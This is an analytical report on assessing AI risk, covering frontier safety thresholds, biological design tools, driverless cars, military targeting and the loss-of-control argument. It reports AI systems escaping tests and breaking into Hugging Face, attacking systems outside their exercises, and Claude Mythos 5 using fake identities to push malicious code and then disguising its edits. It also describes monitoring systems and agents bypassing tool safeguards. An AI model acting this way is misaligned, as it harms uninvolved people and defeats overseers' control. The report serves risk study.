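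An error of this kind had consequences in July 2026, when unreleased models that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do.

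The incident also shows that testing can be dangerous, whereas a conventional assessment assumes that it happens before anyone can get hurt. Running a tumour detector on old scans can't harm the patients, but giving a capable agent a computer and a hacking exercise can cause harm during the test. Developers therefore need some safeguards before testing has shown them what the risks are.

### Separate paths and fixed domains

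One remedy is to assess the two kinds of system differently. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, define general AI as AI that can handle a wide range of tasks and uses, including ones its developers didn't intend. That is roughly general-purpose AI, not AGI. They propose two paths:

| What to evaluate | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
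| Quality and risk, such as robustness, security and fairness | Yes, against the product's specification | Yes, with broad benchmarks as well |
| Accuracy | Yes, on cases chosen for the task | Yes, with benchmarks first and then chosen cases |
| Capability, including unplanned and dangerous abilities | No | Yes, with benchmarks and then red teaming |

Red teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find out what it will do. Xia and colleagues propose evaluating capability twice, once for the model and once for the whole system, because tools and guardrails change what the system can do.

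The extra row is useful because an assessor who only checks an assistant's accuracy on its advertised tasks won't find out that it can also break into computers. But the framework defines capability evaluation as a comprehensive assessment of a system's overall capabilities, and the arithmetic above suggests that nobody can complete one. Assessors must also choose between two labels to decide which path to follow. The label for a driverless taxi depends on the criterion, and if assessors called it narrow, it would get no capability evaluation.

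In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed fixing a domain in which the model will operate and assessing it there, rather than broadening the assessment to fit a general model. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers specify an "operational design domain", such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. Outside those conditions the assessment no longer applies, and the car should stop or hand over to a driver.

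For a language model, the domain might be drafting discharge letters for adult patients at one hospital, in English, from the patient's own record, with a doctor signing each letter. Almost every step of the tumour detector's assessment then works again. The assessor can list what could go wrong with a letter, collect 3,000 representative records and compare the model's letters with what doctors would have written.

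This seems clearly right for the hospital, which controls how its staff use the system. It helps the model's developer much less, because the developer sells the same model to everyone. Defining a domain also doesn't enforce it. A car can detect rain, but it is harder for software to detect whether a free-text request belongs in a discharge letter. The model also keeps all its other abilities, so an assessment of the letters offers no protection if someone gets around the hospital's software and uses the model directly.

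### Thresholds for particular hazards

Developers of the most capable models have settled on a third approach in their frontier safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will handle severe risks. They choose a few hazards, specify how capable a model would have to be to make each one much worse, and test whether their models are that capable. Asking whether a model can help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent, unlike the open-ended question of whether it is safe, specifies a user, a use and a harm. This gives the assessor much of the information that an intended purpose provides for a tumour detector. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons, for example, cover five stages of an attack, from the initial idea to the release of the agent.

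The OpenAI framework in the table is the April 2025 version, whose thresholds OpenAI was still applying to Astra in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect in July.

| Hazard | OpenAI's thresholds | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: real help for people with basic training in making known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat without human help | Significant help for people with basic technical training. Separately, can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons |
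| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or removes other limits on their scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | None |
| Automated research | High: as useful as giving each OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
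| Sabotage by the AI itself | None, though OpenAI studies several related abilities | Has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that sabotage leading towards a catastrophe is plausible |

The models can discuss any subject, but most of the thresholds concern one subject each. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is the exception, because it depends on how much people rely on a system and what they let it access. The companies also disagree about which hazards need thresholds. A model could reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks without reaching any Anthropic threshold for hacking itself. Both companies have full-time staff studying these hazards, so their disagreement suggests that choosing which hazards to include takes a lot of judgement.

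OpenAI and Anthropic also attach different consequences to a threshold. At OpenAI, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy similarly committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

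OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how a threshold works in practice. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. Astra then scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to write attacks on known software flaws. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had only recently become public. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it succeeded at both. On 1 September Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and OpenAI planned to restrict access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

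This is far more thorough than anything testers could do for a thousand uses at once, and it was possible because the testers knew from the framework where to look.

### Dangers that are not on the list

A list of dangers may omit the next serious one. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories of large-scale risk with 50 contributing sources. The categories include damage to democracy, the economy, the environment and fundamental rights, none of which has a threshold in either framework. The comparison is a little unfair, because the frameworks cover only the most severe harms (for OpenAI, thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), and the companies deal with some lesser harms through other policies. The review also recorded the risks that the papers discussed without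 judging how plausible they were. Because it drew on published papers, it too would miss a danger that nobody had written about.

A more worrying problem is how hazards get onto the companies' lists. OpenAI gives a hazard a threshold only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to the harm.
- Testers can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm would be new, in the sense that people couldn't cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
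- The harm would be immediate or impossible to put right.

The second criterion is practical, since nobody can enforce a threshold they can't measure. But it can also keep a danger off the list because it is hard to test. OpenAI keeps a separate list of abilities for further study, including carrying out long plans without supervision and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. It can't yet measure some of them rigorously. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

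Open-ended testing, in which red teams explore a model without a fixed set of questions, can supplement hazard lists by finding abilities that nobody thought to list. But testers have limited time and tend to spend it on what already worries them. The experts who examined Astra were looking for hacking abilities, and they might not have noticed an equally surprising ability to manipulate share prices. Anthropic's policy offers a partial check by requiring the company to explain in its regular risk reports how it chose which threats to assess, so that outsiders can dispute the choice.

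Monitoring after release reveals more uses, because users try far more things than testers do. It also gives a rough estimate of how incomplete a list of uses is, through a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next request will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of requests so far. If a million requests include 2,000 kinds that came up only once, the next request has about a 1 in 500 chance of being a new kind, though the formula doesn't show whether that use would be dangerous.

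Looking for danger takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern, and estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models by November. But the investigators look for particular things, such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, so they also work from a list, although a broader one.

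Monitoring is good for turning surprises into tests, so the next assessor can check for a hazard that the last one missed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test based on it, with very hard hacking exercises and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

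That works only if the first occurrence is survivable. OpenAI's fifth criterion picks out harms that are immediate or irreversible, which monitoring would catch too late. Leaving a slow or reversible harm off the list, such as bad legal advice or a gradual decline in people's ability to write, matters less because people can notice the damage and respond. The reply therefore fails for a danger that is both unlisted and sudden. The likelihood of such a danger is hard to estimate, because anyone who could describe it well enough to do so could also add it to the list.

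A threshold based on general ability could catch such a danger without being specific to it. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The proposal doesn't specify the limits. Such a threshold would make developers stop and check for dangers even when no listed hazard had got worse, but they couldn't work out from a perplexity score which safeguard to build.

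## Severe risks from specialised systems

A system with only one job can need as much attention as a general model in biology, chemistry, driving and warfare, even though the leading developers set hazard thresholds for their general models.

### The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. The company's model proposed new molecules as possible drugs, and its scoring rewarded predicted usefulness and penalised predicted toxicity. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers had the model favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new molecules predicted to be even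 more toxic.

The 40,000 molecules are only predictions. Nobody made or tested them, and some may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. Software of this kind is least reliable on molecules unlike those it learned from. The known agents had been in the scientific literature for decades, and a would-be poisoner's main difficulty is making and handling them, not thinking of them.

The experiment's implications for assessment are more worrying. The model had one task in one domain both before and after the change. An assessor who started from the intended purpose would probably have recorded the toxicity predictor as a safety feature, even though a model that can recognise poisons well enough to avoid them can also be used to search for them.

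### Surveys of biological models

Researchers have since tried to work out how many specialised biology models could do serious harm. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes a study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The two organisations collected 1,131 tools from the literature, experts and targeted searches, although a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), gives the number as 1,107. They narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier, and then to 57 that covered a variety of tasks and designs. They gave each of the 57 a score that combined how much its abilities could help someone do harm with how mature and available it was.

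RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools it assessed "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

Bengio and colleagues report that eight of the 13 high-concern tools (61.5%) were fully open source, but availability counted towards the score, so open tools were more likely to be rated Red. They also report a more useful result, that the study found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get. Developers don't seem to hold back riskier tools more than others, though a sample of 57 could be too small to show a modest tendency to do so.

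The index scores potential for misuse, and a high score is not evidence that anyone could carry out an attack. Still, some AI-generated designs now work when built. Zakaria cites an experiment in which researchers used generative models to design complete viral genomes, built them, and got working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, so they were no danger to people.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* looked at safeguards in 1,196 models, mostly released since September 2024. It found documented safeguards in 95% of the frontier language models but only 1.4% of the more than 1,100 specialised models, which works out to about 17. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment, and most of those were frontier language models.

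The 1.4% figure overstates the problem, because many of these models probably don't need safeguards. Even among the 57 state-of-the-art tools in the RAND study, about half needed no immediate action. Epoch AI's earlier survey, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, also found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The share of the 13 Red tools that lack safeguards would be a better measure of the problem, but neither survey gives it.

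### Why refusal training does not carry over

Trainers teach a chat model to refuse by giving it harmful requests and rewarding it for declining. This works fairly well because people write their requests in ordinary language, which often reveals what they want, and because the model can reply "I can't help with that".

A protein-design model may receive a shape or part of a sequence and return a complete sequence. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could submit the same input, which would give the model no way to tell them apart. The model also can't refuse a request in words, because its output is a string of letters that stand for amino acids.

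Developers can add a filter to block dangerous outputs, but they first need to know which outputs are dangerous. For a new molecule, the filter would itself be a toxicity predictor, the same component that the 2022 team reversed to favour toxic molecules. Biological sequences pose a similar problem. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found AI-generated protein sequences that kept harmful structures but got past the screening tools DNA suppliers use. That finding prompted work on better screening.

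Developers also can't ensure that a filter stays in place once people run the model on their own computers. Epoch AI found that 58% of the models in its newer survey came with public code for running them. Some developers instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded certain pathogen sequences. But Epoch AI warns that anyone who has a model's weights can restore a missing ability by fine-tuning it on the right data. Keeping the model private is more robust. Google DeepMind restricts its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers, though this also excludes everyone else who might have used it well.

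Tests for chat models are also hard to apply to specialised tools. A red team can ask a chat model about a known weapon and compare the answer with what experts know. But as GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out, checking whether a biological tool can design a worse virus could mean making the virus. GovAI suggests that governments instead regularly review the published literature for evidence of dangerous abilities. This is much safer, but it would miss unpublished work.

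### Driverless cars

A molecule designed by an AI system can't hurt anyone until someone makes it, but a driverless car's system controls the steering and braking, so its mistakes take effect immediately.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system failed to register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Pulling over is normally sensible after a crash, but a human driver who had just run someone over would probably have got out to look first.

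Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that NHTSA fined the company another $1.5 million and that the state revoked its permit. Cruise temporarily stopped all operations.

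Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now has a far better safety record than that crash might suggest. In September 2026, it reported on 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had roughly 1,025.

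These are Waymo's own figures, but the evidence behind them looks solid. Quartz (2026), covering very similar earlier results, reports that the research has been peer reviewed and that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are too rare for the data to establish much about the death rate. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and by the rule of three, even zero deaths in 270 million miles would only rule out a rate above about 1.1 per 100 million.

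The averages also don't show that every car in a fleet can share the same fault, a weakness human drivers don't have. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining 2,895 Waymo cars because some have passed school buses with flashing red lights. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Waymo had issued a recall and said its software fix had reached every affected car by mid-November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that. Faulty software can endanger children in every city where the company operates, not just on one driver's route.

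### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is a specialised product for military intelligence and targeting. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, says it analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Citing Reuters, he adds that the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

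The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or about one every 86 seconds. But planners may have prepared many of the targets beforehand, and different teams could have reviewed them at the same time.

One of the sites hit that day was a girls' primary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have told reporters that US forces were involved, and press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

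It is therefore still unclear how much Maven contributed. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. This may be true, but Palantir's statement carries limited weight while the main investigation remains secret. If old data was the cause, Maven could have worked as designed and still presented a school to an officer as a military site.

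The role of Anthropic's general model, Claude, is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, and International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) covers Iran's accusation that the US used both, though Iran is a party to the war. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Dario Amodei says that a human makes the final decision and that he doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike. His uncertainty is itself a problem because a developer can't assess the risk of a use it can't see, and any use here would have been inside another company's product on a military network.

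For human approval to protect people, the human also needs time to check. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, unchallenged false assumptions were already a common cause of civilian deaths, and AI can speed up that kind of error.

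People can make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. A fair test of the software would compare civilian harm with and without it, but there is little evidence of that kind. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of early American use of Maven in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced and found no evidence that the software reduced it. But the rise could have had other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes.

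### What determines how severe the harm is

The number of tasks a system can do explains very little about these cases. The harm an output can do and the number of steps between the output and an injury matter more. A driving system's output controls the car directly. An officer has to approve a target on a list, and someone with the equipment and skill has to make a molecule, so other people have more chances to intervene.

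How widely a specialised system can cause harm depends largely on what it controls or helps to make. A car can hit only the people near it, so a fleet causes a disaster only if many cars fail. A poison harms the people exposed to it, while a contagious virus can spread from them to many others. Biological models therefore seem the most likely of these systems to contribute to a global catastrophe, even though their outputs are the furthest from causing harm directly.

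A developer can sometimes prevent further deaths by withdrawing a system, as Cruise could by taking its cars off the road. But a developer can't recall a biological model after thousands of people have downloaded it, as Zakaria notes, and a government may be unable to contain an epidemic.

Autonomy has a less consistent effect. The driverless car has the most autonomy of these systems and a good safety record, while the drug-discovery model had almost none and produced a list of potential poisons. Autonomy makes harm worse mainly by removing a person who would have noticed the error. When a person has only moments to approve a target, the system is more autonomous in practice than its design suggests.

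### The case for worrying less

How far harm from a specialised system can spread depends on its domain. A fault in Waymo's software won't help anyone forge documents or attack a power station, so driverless cars fit the argument that narrow systems are low risk because their harm stays in their own domain. The argument is weaker for biology models, because a virus made with a model's help would cause harm outside biology.

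The evidence mostly supports the claim that specialised systems' hazards are also easier to list. The RAND team, for example, could sort biological tools into eight categories and decide which abilities to look for in each. But even a complete list can coexist with poor protection. Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses, although everybody knew they had to and the company had already tried to fix the fault. Outdated intelligence is an equally familiar hazard in war, and it has still led to failures.

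The best defence of specialised tools may be that they need skilled users. Using an advanced biological tool usually means choosing the right one, preparing the data, writing some code and interpreting technical results. Those requirements exclude most people, including most who might want to do harm, but they exclude far fewer if a general assistant can do the same work.

### General assistants as operators

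The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) sets out how this could happen. The Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, thinks assistants could help beginners choose and run tools, fix errors and interpret the results. They might also help experts do more by coordinating several tools and improving designs. An assistant could increase the danger just by making existing tools usable by more people, even if it made no scientific discovery.

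There is some direct evidence for the first part. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on language models could begin using biological tools. They concluded that this could lower the expertise people need, and called for tests of whether the agents can also produce designs. An agent that can choose and start a tool may still be unable to get a dangerous result from it, and a beginner with a working design would still need to make it in a laboratory. The skill barrier has therefore weakened for computer work, but there is much less evidence that it has weakened for laboratory work.

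Even so, an assessor who tests the assistant and the tool separately could find both acceptable and miss what they can do together. The Forum recommends testing them in combination. Combining them also makes narrow and general systems harder to compare, because the general assistant acts as the skilled user of a specialised tool that has the dangerous ability.

The combination has one safety advantage, because the assistant receives the request in words and can refuse it where the tool can't. The Forum cites recent experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside individual tools, so the assistant may be the only part able to refuse. But people can remove refusals from an assistant with open weights, and experts can still run the tools themselves. The Forum therefore also wants DNA suppliers to screen their orders, which applies whether the design came from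 a specialised model, a general assistant or a textbook.

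## What breadth contributes to the risk of losing human control

Writers who single out general AI as a special danger usually have the loss-of-control argument in mind, but only part of that argument depends on breadth. The argument concerns AI systems that would pursue a goal, work out that people might get in the way, and act to prevent that. A biology model that thousands of people have downloaded is also hard to withdraw, but only because people keep their copies, not because the model does anything to stay in use.

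### The argument in six premises

Authors divide the argument up differently. This version splits it so that each premise depends mainly on one property.

| Premise | Needs breadth? | Needs autonomy? | Needs high performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system chooses actions by how well they serve a goal | No | A little, since it picks its own steps | No |
| 2. The goal isn't the one its makers intended | No | No | No |
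| 3. Keeping resources and avoiding correction would help it reach that goal | No | No | No |
| 4. The system can work this out from what it knows about people, institutions and its own situation | Yes | No | Some |
| 5. It can act on this before anyone stops it | No | Yes | No |
| 6. Its actions succeed although people resist | Probably | Usually | Yes, at least in skills such as hacking or persuasion |

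A superhuman chess engine satisfies the first premise. It even does something like seeking resources within the game, since it protects its queen in nearly any plan. But it represents only the board, the pieces and the rules, so its search can't include a plan to stop the operator from closing the program. Running it on a computer a thousand times faster would only make it search the same game more deeply.

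Unintended goals are common in narrow systems too. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a program that OpenAI researchers trained to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, expecting this to make it finish the race. Instead the boat circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets while catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored about 20% more than human players. The researchers could simply turn it off and change the reward.

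Meta's Cicero (2022) is a harder case because it had some social skill. It played the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances in ordinary language and often betray them. Cicero predicted what the other players would do, wrote messages to win their support, and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. It therefore had a model of people, but only as players of the game. Its planning, like a chess engine's, didn't take into account the engineers who ran it.

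The fourth premise therefore depends more on a particular kind of knowledge than on how many tasks a system can do. A system could understand data centres, managers and off switches without being able to write a sonnet. In practice, leading models have both this knowledge and a wide range of abilities, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human text. That text includes sonnets as well as information about how companies work, how people get around rules, and how developers test and correct AI systems.

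### Means that serve almost any end

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave the standard defence of the third premise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that a few intermediate aims would help an intelligent agent reach almost any final goal: preserving itself, keeping its goals unchanged, improving its own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources. For example, a machine with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of making paperclips would both achieve less if someone switched them off.

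A toy example shows why the claim covers so many goals. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten final situations. Switching it off leads to one of them, and it can reach the other nine only if it stays on. If its goal ranks the ten in random order, there is a 90% chance that the agent must stay on to reach the situation it ranks highest. With 1,000 situations, the chance is 99.9%. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved more general results of this kind for environments with certain symmetries.

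Training doesn't draw goals at random, though, and a useful goal can have limits. A program that has to translate one letter by five o'clock gains nothing from a second data centre. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that even a limited goal might not stop an agent from using more resources. An agent told to make a million paperclips could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. His argument is sound for an agent that maximises its chance of success, but it is much weaker for a system that stops when the result looks good enough. Epoch AI's complaint about the leading models in November 2026 was partly that they settled for their first attempts. How persistently a system pursues a goal seems to depend on its training and the task, so it has to be tested.

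Bostrom allowed that an AI could be powerful without being broad. He listed six abilities that could give an AI great power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. He thought it unclear whether a machine could have some of these for long without getting the rest, but he could imagine a specialised engineering AI that was brilliant at designing molecular machines and had no other skills. Such a system might give its owner overwhelming power, but it would be unlikely to take that power for itself, because without strategic or social skills it would have trouble recognising the opportunity.

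### Strategic awareness without generality

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) avoids making generality a condition at all. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the dangerous kind of system by three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
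- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* That model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the world.

He then estimated the chance of disaster by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities, each given that the earlier conditions hold. He gave 65% to such systems being feasible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. He gave 65% to some such systems seeking power in damaging ways, 40% to people permanently losing power as a result, and 95% to that loss being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not include the number of tasks a system can do in any of the six conditions.

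A system could meet Carlsmith's criterion of strategic awareness without being able to do many tasks. A planning system for a military campaign, for example, might model commanders, supply lines and the loss of its own communications while being useless at tax advice. An assessor who classed it as narrow and looked no further would miss strategic awareness where it could matter a great deal. A critic could say that the criterion still amounts to breadth, because understanding what would follow from gaining power over people requires knowing about money, law, computers and human psychology, and a system that knows all this can do a great many tasks. That seems right for the language models that companies sell today, but not for the military planner. Carlsmith's criterion is harder to test than a count of tasks, but it identifies the knowledge on which the argument depends.

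### Breadth without one powerful agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a way to get the benefits of general capability without the risks of a general agent. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each of which would do a bounded task with bounded resources and then stop. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services as needed. Together they could do nearly anything, but no single service would have both broad abilities and a long-term goal.

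Commercial AI has not developed this way. Companies now sell one general model for translation, circuit design and much of the work in between. The writer Gwern Branwen had predicted the trouble in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents would beat passive tools commercially because they act faster and can choose what to learn from and what to compute. Drexler adapted his proposal in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), arguing that a general model can still fill bounded roles. One copy proposes plans, others criticise them, people choose, and further copies carry out separate steps. This is a reasonable way to organise work, but the safety of the whole system then depends on keeping the roles separate.

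In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence (close to what other authors call performance). AlphaFold is very high only in intelligence. A driverless taxi combines autonomy with good performance at one job, and a chatbot with no tools combines generality with good performance but has little autonomy. Aguirre would keep building such systems under suitable safeguards but would not build systems that are high in all three. Bans that exempt narrow systems rest on roughly the same reasoning.

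Autonomy can be easier to add to a model than generality or performance. Making a model general and capable takes a great deal of money and computing, but making it autonomous may take only a program that feeds each answer back in as the next request and gives the model a browser. A chatbot outside Aguirre's danger zone can therefore enter it quickly, with the same weights. Aguirre can reply that this makes it more urgent to control the addition of autonomy, and a company can indeed limit the tools and running time of a model on its own servers. But nobody controls that step for a model whose weights anyone can download, so any limit would have to apply to generality or performance.

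*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would keep the generality and remove the agency. One part would build theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities attached. The system would be trained to explain what people write, so it would treat a sentence such as "I'm the rightful owner of this account" as something somebody said, which may or may not be true. It would have no goals in the world and few means of acting on it, but it could know as much about people and institutions as any agent. It would keep the knowledge in the fourth of the six premises and aim to remove the goal in the first.

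A user could still turn the Scientist AI's answers into actions by asking which step is most likely to make a company fail, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. The user and the AI together would then behave like an agent with all of the AI's breadth. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues accept that people could misuse the Scientist AI, and also want to use it as a guardrail on agents that others will build anyway. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if the estimate is too high.

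That is probably the most practical part of the proposal, but the limit has to account for how many actions an agent takes. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. An agent that takes 10,000 independent actions, each just under the limit, has about a 63% chance of causing such harm at least once. The guardrail would also need to evaluate each action as part of the agent's overall plan, since creating an email account is almost always harmless unless the account is for a person who doesn't exist.

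### A cybersecurity test in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered that exception in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which AI agents had to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts. As it normally did, AISI had left the internet connected and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most the models could do.

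In ten of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

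According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's analysis, the model first tried approaches within the rules, but these failed, partly because the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended route. It then noticed a test machine that contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project unrelated to the exercise. An outside developer ran some of the model's code in a protected environment and warned the maintainers. A second fake account then vouched for the proposed change. The maintainers never accepted it, and the run ended when the model used up its token allowance. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

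The episode fits some of the six premises better than others. AISI set the goal, so only the means were unintended. AISI says that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems, and nothing in its account suggests that any agent tried to avoid being switched off. But the model acquired resources, namely accounts and false identities, and tried to stop people from correcting what it had done, all to finish a bounded task of the kind Drexler hoped would be safe. Separation between the runs also failed. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind.

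### What AISI and Anthropic made of it

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise, so the model may have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

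After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16 in place, it went on attacking in all 25 runs. So few runs are compatible with a true stopping rate as high as about 11%, but even that is far below the rate at which the model said an attack was out of bounds. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was added, the model attacked in only three of 25 runs. It seems to have responded better to an order than to facts that should have led it to the same conclusion.

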